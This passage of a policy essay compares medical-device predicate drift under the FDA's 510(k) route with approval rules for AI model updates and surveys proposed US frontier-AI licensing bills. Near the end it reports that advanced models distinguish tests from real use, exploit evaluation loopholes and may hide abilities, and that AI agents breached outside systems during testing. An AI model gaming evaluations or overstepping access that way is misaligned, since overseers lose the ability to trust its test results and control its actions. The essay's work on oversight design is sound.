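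The second, much larger study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023), used a program to extract predicates from the public documents for 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had been recalled in a Class I or Class II recall. The researchers then estimated how many percentage points each feature of the predicates added to a device's chance of recall.

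Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls added 9.3 percentage points to a device's chance of recall, which is most of the way to doubling the average risk. Devices that cited more predicates were also recalled more often, as the FDA's internal analysis had suggested in 2010, but the effect was modest. Citing one standard deviation more predicates (a typical amount of variation between devices) added 1.25 points. Contrary to what many reformers assumed, a device's chance of recall was 0.8 points lower when its newest predicate was one standard deviation older.

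Everhart and colleagues call their study exploratory, and the reason for each result is uncertain. Newer predicates might be worse because nobody has had time to discover their faults, or companies may cite recent predicates mainly in fast-moving fields, such as software, where recalls are common anyway.

Banning the worst predicates would probably have prevented few recalls. About 280 devices, or 0.8%, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the whole 9.3-point increase, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. A ban could still be worthwhile, because this estimate leaves out predicates with one or two recalls and counts a mislabelled box the same as a lethal pump.

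Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles found similar results in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, which covers devices cleared from 2008 to 2020. They trained an algorithm to predict recalls from the information the FDA has when an application arrives. Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, it ranks the recalled device as riskier about three times in four. Recent recalls among a device's predicates strongly predicted its own recall, and newer predicates were again associated with more recalls. Once the model accounted for how recent the predicates' recalls were, the number of Class I recalls among them was not a significant predictor.

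They also counted how often a device cited predicates with a different FDA product code, a rough proxy for how far it had moved from them, and found no significant link with recalls. This is mild evidence against the idea that devices are more dangerous when they differ more from their predicates, but product codes don't measure how much a design changed.

These studies examined the predicates a company cited in its application. None of them measured predicate creep, which is the distance from the first device in the chain, perhaps seven generations back. They give fairly good evidence that devices whose predicates had problems tend to have more problems themselves. Whether long chains are more dangerous than short ones is still unknown, and it would be hard to find out because of the missing records that kept Robles from mapping most orthopaedic devices.

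### Replacing the route or keeping it

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process and recommend improvements. In 2011 the Institute concluded that the process could not ensure that devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it instead.

Its argument rests on two weaknesses already described, not on recall statistics. Nobody may ever have assessed the predicate, and a company can choose a poor one. More careful reviewers would not fix either problem, because both come from the legal standard reviewers apply.

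Congress and the FDA kept the 510(k) route. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), by the Washington lawyer Shapiro, is the fullest defence of that choice. It argues that critics compare the route with the 1976 plan, which never worked. Classifying the existing devices alone took 14 years, and the FDA issued very few of the performance standards meant for Class II. Shapiro thinks Congress greatly overestimated what a central regulator could do, and that the American device industry "might have been strangled in the crib" without the 510(k) route.

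The workload figures support him. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that from 2003 to 2007 the FDA evaluated 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices through the 510(k) route, and 217 original PMA applications. Full PMA reviews of all 13,199, at the Supreme Court's figure of 1,200 hours each, would have taken nearly 16 million hours, or about 1,600 people working full time for five years. The 510(k) reviews, at 20 hours each, would have needed about 26 people over the same period. The hours date from the 1980s and are only approximate, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Manufacturers would also have had to run thousands of clinical trials, many for products that differed little from ones already in use.

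Shapiro's other main argument is that comparing a device with its predicate gives reviewers useful information. The rules about intended use and new safety questions are meant to ensure that the predicate is relevant, and a reviewer who knows how one infusion pump behaves already knows a lot about the next. Since 1990 the FDA has also been able to set "special controls" for a type of Class II device, such as a performance standard or guidance on when a company needs clinical data. It can also ask for clinical data in individual cases. The FDA does turn some applications down, and it cleared about 90% of those 13,199 submissions.

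This is a strong defence of comparison when the predicate has a long record of use, but a weaker one when the predicate is recent. In the study by Everhart and colleagues, a device's newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average and its oldest was 7.4. That may be long enough to judge a thermometer, but it isn't long enough to judge a hip implant that surgeons expect to last for decades. The predicate may also be a different kind of product. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI-based devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 descended directly from devices that did not use AI.

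Shapiro sets aside the high-risk (Class III) devices that came through the 510(k) route, calling them a transitional problem irrelevant to how the route works for Class I and II. That excludes metal-on-metal hips and 13 of the 80 recalled devices in Zuckerman's study, but not mesh, which was in Class II when the FDA cleared it for prolapse.

Requiring premarket approval for every device would not have solved the problem either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes work by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls. The researchers concluded that evaluation before sale cannot predict safety well on its own, and that regulators need to monitor devices closely once patients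 have them.

The evidence supports keeping some form of comparison for most devices. It also supports the Institute's narrower point that a finding of equivalence should not be treated as a finding of safety.

### What the reforms changed

The binding rules on predicates have changed little since 1990. A voluntary recall still does not disqualify a predicate, and almost all recalls are voluntary. Congress did make a useful change in 2012 by letting the FDA move a type of device between classes by administrative order instead of a full regulation. Shapiro expected this to speed up the work on old Class III devices. A change of class is binding and can stop a chain by requiring the next device of that type to have a PMA.

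Most of the other reforms are advice. According to a trade-press commentary republished by Medtec China, FDA guidance in 2014 discouraged split predicates. A company can take a different approach from the one in guidance if that approach meets the law.

In November 2018 the FDA, under its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said that companies should compare new devices with more modern technology. It suggested publishing a list of cleared devices that relied on older predicates, starting with predicates more than ten years old. The list would have embarrassed companies but not stopped them from using old predicates. The FDA asked for public comments in January 2019 and later dropped the focus on age. Its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains that an older implant may have years of safety data, while for software a recent predicate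 may have better security.

The FDA was right to drop the ten-year limit. It would not have affected the first vaginal tape, whose predicate was 14 months old, and it would have encouraged companies to cite the most recent link in a chain. The Medtec China commentary describes how a company whose new device turns out worse than its predicate could cite that new device in its next application and avoid a comparison with the better original. The later finding that newer predicates are associated with slightly more recalls is another reason not to set an age limit.

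The FDA created one alternative to direct comparison with a predicate. According to Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*, the "Safety and Performance Based Pathway" emphasises agreed technical standards instead. This is a better defence against drift, because a standard stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. But the pathway is optional, so a manufacturer can still use an ordinary predicate.

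In September 2023, the FDA published a draft to replace the age proposal. It recommends that companies choose a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods, that performs at least as well as expected, that has no unresolved safety problems from its design or use, and that has had no recall because of its design. Two companion drafts covered clinical data in 510(k) submissions and evidence for implants.

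The advice about recalls addresses the pattern that Kadakia and colleagues found. It would have helped less with the mesh chain, because the FDA cleared Ethicon's tape more than a year before Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, and later companies could cite the tape instead of ProteGen. Even a final version would not be binding. In the draft, "should" means that the FDA recommends something but does not require it, and the draft does not change the legal test for equivalence.

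The guidance was still unfinished more than two years later. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it and both companion drafts on an "Under Construction" list, below two lists of guidance that the agency hoped to publish that year, which included other subjects such as pre-approved change plans. According to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*, the agency works on "Under Construction" documents as resources permit, and aims to finalise, withdraw, reopen or reissue 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comments. The original comment period on the predicate draft ran until about December 2023, so the three years end in December 2026.

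The priorities for fiscal 2027 don't suggest much urgency about predicates. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI-enabled devices, generative AI and robotic surgery among the top subjects and does not mention predicates. Surgical robots were on the "Under Construction" list a year earlier, so guidance on that list does sometimes become a priority.

Some researchers want clearances to expire. Dai, a co-author of a study of recalled AI-enabled devices, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device still had no public clinical data, validation after release or proof that it worked in practice. A device that lost its clearance might also stop serving as a predicate, depending on how Congress or the FDA wrote the rule.

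Policy in 2026 has mostly focused on other issues. The latest agreement between the FDA and industry on user fees, which help fund reviews, concentrates on consistent reviews and domestic priorities, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. The agency also plans to exempt some devices from the 510(k) requirement, according to RAPS's *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*.

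## Why a series of acceptable changes can end in an unacceptable product

So many records are missing that recall data can't show whether long predicate chains are dangerous. The narrower question of how far a product could move from its original version has a mathematical answer. It could move very far, even if a regulator checked every change against the previous version without making a mistake and nobody acted in bad faith.

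*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) analyzes this problem for medical software that learns from data. The FDA had just proposed letting companies file a plan for future updates and, once the agency approved it, release any update that met the plan's terms without another review. The proposal had no specific rules for deciding which updates should pass, so the paper compares several.

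Drug researchers call this danger "bio-creep". A non-inferiority trial only has to show that a new drug is no worse than an older one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparator for the next generation of trials. Regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If each new drug only just met that standard, the third in a chain would have a quarter of the first drug's effect and the fourth an eighth. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo.

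### What counts as an acceptable update

Software that detects a disease usually has two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it meets two conditions:

- On every measure, the new version is no worse than its comparator by more than the margin.
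- On at least one measure, the new version is better.

In symbols, where m_k is the score on measure k and ε_k is the margin for that measure:

m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(new) > m_k(old) for at least one k

The margin is justified because a version that catches many more cancers may also alarm a few more healthy people, and a rule with no margin would block that version.

If each change may make a measure worse by some margin, a series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable product. Similarly, a row of houses each a mile from the next can stretch across a country. With a margin of zero, no series of changes could make any measure worse, but any larger margin removes that guarantee.

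Two versions can each be an acceptable update to the other. If one has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.91, and the other has the reverse, each is slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. A developer could switch back and forth between them indefinitely and have every change approved.

### How twenty passes add up to a failure

The paper's main example has a margin of 0.05 on both measures. Each update loses half the margin (0.025) on one measure and gains a quarter of it (0.0125) on the other, and the next update does the opposite. Suppose both scores start at 0.90:

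| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the last version | Against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 | Pass | Pass |
| Update 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Pass | Fail |

Each update passes when compared with the version before it, using only half the allowed margin. But every two updates lower both scores by 0.0125, so after twenty updates both have fallen by 0.125. The share of ill patients missed rises from 10% with the original to 22.5% with the twentieth update.

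The second update already fails when compared with the original, because it is better on neither measure. Both scores are only 0.0125 lower, which is within the margin. A rule with only the margin would have allowed six updates and stopped the seventh, which would have put sensitivity 0.0625 below the original. A regulator who copies the margin but leaves out the second condition therefore gets a much weaker rule, even if each update is compared with the original.

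The example is also fairly mild. Under the same definition, an update could lose the full 0.05 on one measure and gain almost nothing on the other. After 20 such updates, both scores would be about 0.40, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding measures would make the problem worse, because with ten, an update could lose 0.05 on nine, gain slightly on the tenth, and still pass.

### How the approval policies performed

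Feng and colleagues simulated developers who proposed a new version in every round, and tested different policies for approving those versions. One policy compared each proposal with the last approved version, and another compared it with the first. Both required statistical evidence at the usual 5% level. They also tested two extremes, approving everything and never approving an update.

The two most careful policies compared each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first comparison the proposal failed. Both also had an error budget. The simpler policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each new test used part of this budget, and that part became available again once the test dropped out of the window.

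The table gives the sensitivity of the approved software in three of the simulations. (Specificity was almost the same.) "Average" means the average over all rounds.

| Policy | Declining versions: final | Versions that rise and fall: final | Versions that rise and fall: average | Large improvements: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Compare with the last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
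| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| Compare with all, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.753 |
| Approve everything | – | 0.711 | 0.762 | 0.790 |

The first simulation used the deterioration pattern from the worked example. Under the policy that compares each update with the last version, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. The fall was smaller than the arithmetic allows because the developer had to prove each small gain statistically, and the policy approved only about nine updates in 200 rounds. The other testing policies approved about one update and then stopped.

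The second simulation had the opposite result. The proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse for ten rounds and getting better for ten. Comparison with the first version now did worst of all the policies that tested anything, because once the software had improved, versions much worse than the current one could still beat the original. This policy approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, and in its worst window an average of 6.3 approvals were bad. Comparison with the last version did well here because it made the developer protect each improvement.

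Neither the first version nor the last is a safe comparator on its own. Comparing each new version with the first prevents a slow decline below the starting point, but lets an improved product slip back to it. Comparing it with the last makes a sudden drop unlikely to be approved, but can let a slow decline through. If a new version must be acceptable against every approved version, it can never score more than one margin below the best of them, apart from statistical errors.

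That protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the policies all ended with a sensitivity of about 0.80, but the all-versions policy got there more slowly and averaged 0.753, against 0.771 for the policy that compared each update with the last version. (The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between two of the final models, which its results table doesn't show.) A more elaborate form of the all-versions policy, which earned extra budget whenever the software had clearly improved on an earlier benchmark, averaged only slightly more, 0.757. Such delays could lead to deaths if the software is a diagnostic tool, but a few extra weeks of review are easier to justify for an AI model that might help someone make a weapon.

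The error budget is also less strict than it sounds. An average of 0.2 bad approvals every 15 rounds allows about one every 75 rounds, or roughly six years of monthly updates. The authors acknowledge that no such policy can limit errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates, and suggest a comprehensive review by human experts every couple of years.

### Why repeated testing makes a false pass more likely

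Even with the right comparator, a test can wrongly pass a bad update, and with enough attempts it will. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates and a developer submits 20 of them, each with a fresh, independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 50 bad updates it is 92%. If each update is compared with the last version, the mistake then becomes permanent, because the bad update is the comparator for the next one.

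Reusing the same test questions adds another problem because the developer learns from every result. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each had passed. When a change passed, the developer pushed further in that direction. Each test had a 10% error rate, and at least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test showed an improvement of at least 0.02 on a standard accuracy score, while true accuracy had fallen by 0.025 on average.

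Statistical corrections kept the chance of any such mistake to 10%, but the simplest one was very conservative. In a second simulation, where most changes were good, it approved about two updates, while the best method approved 5.5.

A developer can also get a false pass from a single submission by making many candidates and submitting the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck, and luck tends to add more to it as the number of candidates grows. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this effect with fairly small prediction models on several collections of datasets. When any update that raised the score was accepted, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. That share was 38% to 64% among updates that gained half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that gained more than two points. Small gains are therefore the least reliable,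 which is a problem for a regime that reviews many small updates. Sunaryono reduced the overall share to 1.7% or less by choosing updates on one set of data, judging them on another, and requiring a minimum gain.

Adding test cases reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased grader. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated 3,000 series of ten updates each, with a grader that overrated every new version by 0.25 on the main measure. An approval rule based on the grader's scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series, whether it used 5,000 test cases per update or 80,000. When the grader was first checked against a more reliable procedure, the rule accepted no harmful updates. The simulation used invented numbers rather than data from real AI agents, but the point about sample size is general.

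In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, a new version failed unless the data showed it was acceptable. If an AI licence instead let a model pass unless the test showed it was dangerous, the developer would benefit from a small or badly designed test.

### Choosing reference points for an AI licence

The definition of an acceptable update needs changes before it can be used in an AI licence. It counts a higher score as better on every measure, and it lets a gain on one measure offset a small loss on another. A licensing authority needs some measures to stay low, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and others to stay high, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refuses. A better score at programming should not offset a worse score on either kind of measure.

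Lonkar requires an update to improve on the current version in at least one of its main tasks, but compares the abilities that must not get worse with a fixed reference version. An update must also pass mandatory checks, such as limits on which tools an AI agent may use, and no score can make up for failing one.

The simulations suggest comparing a new model's safeguards with the best approved so far and also setting an absolute minimum. Suppose a model refused 90% of dangerous requests when it got its licence and an update raised that to 99%. A minimum of 90% alone would allow the next update to undo the whole improvement.

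Harmful ability needs a different reference point because it tends to rise with general capability. Few useful successors would pass a rule against being more dangerous than the first version, while nearly all could pass a rule that only forbids being much more dangerous than the last one. An absolute ceiling is better, set at the level of ability that the authority considers too dangerous without stronger safeguards.

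In the earlier example, each update adds four points on a test of weapons-related biology. If the licensed model scores 30 and the ceiling is 50, the sixth update fails because it scores 54. The ceiling works however many updates the developer makes, because it doesn't depend on the previous version's score.

But a ceiling only works if someone reruns the test. If only a jump of more than five points triggers a retest, the model passes 50 unnoticed. The tested model also has to be the one people are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that when companies change a deployed model without notice, it may no longer match their compliance documents.

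Sometimes the reference version itself has to change. Lonkar proves that the total loss stays limited if each new reference passes its own comparison with the one before:

total loss ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ

Here ε is the margin for the current version, and each ρ is the loss allowed when one reference replaced another. With a margin of 0.02 and three replacements at 0.01 each, the product can be at most 0.05 worse than the original reference. A regulator can calculate this worst case in advance, as long as the tests are right and the measure stays the same, but the product can still drift.

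AI companies also have to choose a reference point when they judge their own models. Many assess "marginal risk", the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists possible baselines including human performance, the models available in 2023, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. If the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, every release raises it for the next, so the problem of comparing a model only with its last version extends to the whole industry. GovAI warns that judging risk relative to competitors could erode safety standards through a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed.

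There is a reasonable case for judging a model by its marginal risk. If an ability is already cheap and easy to get, one more model that has it adds little danger, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for models whose weights anyone can download. GovAI replies that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions, and that accidents, such as bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users. The argument is also weaker for a licensing authority than for a company, because a company can't control its competitors, while an authority can apply the same ceiling to every company in its country.

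Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, considers both relative change and absolute risk. The company promises a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Small gains across several releases can therefore add up to trigger an analysis, although each analysis raises the baseline for the next and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Reports due every three to six months must also assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an oversight trust must both approve the report. Relative change is a fairly good trigger for a review, provided the review judges absolute risk.

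### Where AI models break the assumptions

The worked example needs almost no assumptions because it follows from the definition of an acceptable update, but the error limits in the simulations depend on several. The most important is a constant population, meaning that the patients and the link between their data and their illnesses stay much the same over time. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the versions change frequently. Software updated under the all-versions policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that was never updated, because the policy had approved versions whose apparent advantage didn't last.

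In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) notes that even software that never changes can perform worse as patients and medical practice change. The paper proposes letting the software withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty, when conditions are changing too fast. This keeps the average loss below a known limit if the changes are gradual.

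An AI model's users include people who are trying to defeat its safeguards. A model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests in March may refuse a far smaller share in June, because attackers have found new ways of asking and shared them. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections against weapons misuse will keep meeting its recommended standard, partly because attackers continually adapt. An authority would therefore have to retest safeguards periodically, even if the developer had changed nothing.

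Unlike a blood-test algorithm, an AI model can also behave differently during testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that hides an ability during a test could pass however low the capability ceiling was set, and a larger test wouldn't reveal the ability.

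The medical simulations also had a steady supply of new patients whose true condition eventually became known. In most of the simulations, the policies got at least 200 new cases every round. Evaluators of AI models can't collect 200 new cases a month of people trying to build biological weapons with a model's help, so they have to use substitutes, such as written questions or supervised laboratory tasks. Good substitutes are expensive enough that evaluators will be tempted to reuse them.

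Finally, Feng and colleagues assumed that the software's intended use stayed the same and that the chosen measures covered what mattered. A general-purpose model can acquire a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Tests also become less useful over time, and the authority will sometimes have to replace one. Losses measured on the old and new tests can't simply be added, so the limit Lonkar proved no longer holds automatically. Running both tests on the same reference model would help relate the two sets of scores, but only if the authority had kept a working copy of that model.

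## Deciding what the AI licence covers and when it is required

Before an authority can set a ceiling or choose a reference point, a law has to specify what needs a licence. The licence could cover the model, the company that develops it, or a particular use of it. The law also has to specify when the developer must apply, which could be before training, before staff use the model inside the company, or before release.

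### The model, the developer or the use

The FDA already licenses AI by use when it clears software that reads medical scans. Licensing by use suits harms that depend on the setting, because a regulator that knows radiology can judge how accurate a scan reader needs to be. But someone building a biological weapon will not apply for permission to use a model that way. Licensing by use also depends on how broadly the law describes each use. Surgical mesh went from repairing hernias to repairing the pelvic floor while staying in the same regulatory class, and a model that answers questions on any subject could shift much further from its original use.

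Licensing the model addresses a dangerous ability at its source, whoever ends up using the model, and gives the authority something it can test. But the law then has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, which medical-device law did badly. Testing the model also reveals little about how well the company guards the weights against theft.

A developer licence can cover security, incident reporting and models that the company never sells. Banking law works roughly this way, since a bank needs permission to operate but not to make each loan. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model. A developer licence also does not apply to anyone outside the covered group, such as a small firm that downloads published weights and fine-tunes them.

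### Before training, internal use or release

Only permission before training can stop a dangerous model from being made. The authority would have very little evidence to judge by, though, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It could check the planned compute and the company's security, and look at how earlier models of similar size turned out. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an early check only for the largest projects, which would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, followed by monitoring.

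Some politicians want to control development more directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. California may do the same. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by the state's governor called in November for power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. Limiting the rate of growth gives regulators time to prepare, but it can't replace an absolute limit on capability because it only restrains a model relative to earlier ones.

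Requiring permission before internal use would catch some harms that a release licence misses, such as those caused by an agent that escapes during testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September AI companies disclosed new incidents in which AI agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites.

A licence for internal use might not have covered those incidents either. Someone has to run a model to test it, and the authority needs the results before it can decide, so the law would have to exempt testing. The exemption would need its own conditions, such as keeping tests on isolated computers. It is also hard to say when internal use begins. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and staff may be writing code with one copy while training continues. A workable rule might require permission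 once anyone outside the testing team can use the model, or once it can act on the company's ordinary network.

Release is the clearest moment to require a licence, and it is when the authority has the most evidence. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it's also the last chance to prevent harm, because withdrawing a licence won't recall the copies people have downloaded. But if a licence is required only at release, a model that a company never releases won't need one, however dangerous it is.

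For the most capable models, it makes sense to require approval before release and a quicker approval before wide internal use. Notifying the authority is probably enough before training, since it would rarely have the evidence to justify a refusal. If companies keep their most capable models for AI research, the decision about internal use matters more than the decision about release.

### The FRONTIER Act: a licence for auditors

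The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Roll Call covered in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the shorter bill in July. That version, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to. It then sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

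| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
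| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo assessment by a licensed verifier |

The licences in this bill go to the verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them after checking their independence and proposed tests. A verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is a sensible protection against one kind of drift. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill makes an exception if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix but the company ignored it, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems.

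The verifier judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Weighing risks against benefits is reasonable for a single model, but over several generations the standard could allow more and more risk as models become more useful.

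Developers that break transparency and reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That could matter even to a very large company, since a year-long violation could cost up to $365 million and a developer that only just qualified for the top tier would have average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year.

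None of this requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The July bill does contain an emergency power, which *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes, that would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls FRONTIER "a visibility bill at heart". That seems right, because the government would learn a lot about the models but would have to make the case for stopping one, and a developer could release its model in the meantime.

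Trahan published a revised version of the July bill in November. The original would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. The revision instead sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also adds catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement as a category. The bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

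### MONITOR and SAFE: permission and federal testers

On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, the only one of the three bills that would license models themselves. Independent organisations would provide the tests, as under FRONTIER. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff had called for a law placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

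The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further in other ways by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

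| | FRONTIER (July) | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed for release | No | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

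In practice, MONITOR and SAFE differ in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR keeps a model unreleased until someone approves it, while SAFE would presumably let a model that met the standards go ahead unless the Secretary stepped in. This makes MONITOR safer if the agency is short of staff, but SAFE does more about models that never leave the company.

SAFE's biggest problem is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues give no review period for MONITOR, although the length of the review would largely determine how much the bill delayed developers.

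All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave room for stronger state laws. What Congress will consider has changed quickly. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described another draft, from Senate negotiators, that would both let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

### What the administration's own reviews involve

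The Trump administration already reviews advanced models before release, through agreements and requests rather than under a statute. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024.

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 shows the process most clearly. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shown officials its launch plans and what the models could do, and had told the government which partners were taking part.

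*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information on the unpublished testing framework. The government then handed over 132 pages of records, but the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they had revealed the framework only "very partly". On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models, but it too was voluntary.

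Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise this approach. That would be an improvement, because a company can more easily challenge a refusal in court if a statute sets out the grounds for refusing. The current arrangement's limited preview is worth copying, because it lets the authority see how a model performs with real users before deciding on a broad release.

### The case for approval and the objections to it

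In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell call this kind of licensing approval regulation. They define it as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. The experiments are a large part of the case for it, because companies have little reason to pay for a study that might count against their own product unless they need the results to sell it. Surgical mesh products could be cleared without a trial, and the first trials typically appeared years later.

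Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows its model best. Salvador argues that approval has worked for drugs and aircraft and could work for the largest AI projects.

Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious. They find that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly, because it's hard to define the product, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some harms, and many companies may build and run one system. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could reduce these problems. The difficulty of defining the product also causes most drift, because a regulator that can't define the product can't tell when it has changed.

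Reviewing an AI model needn't take the several months that critics fear. Developers update their models often, so a review that long would keep useful products from the public and might let foreign competitors catch up. But if a review took 1,200 hours, as the FDA's review of a PMA did, ten people could finish it in three weeks. The slowest part of approving a device is often the clinical trial, and most tests of an AI model are much quicker.

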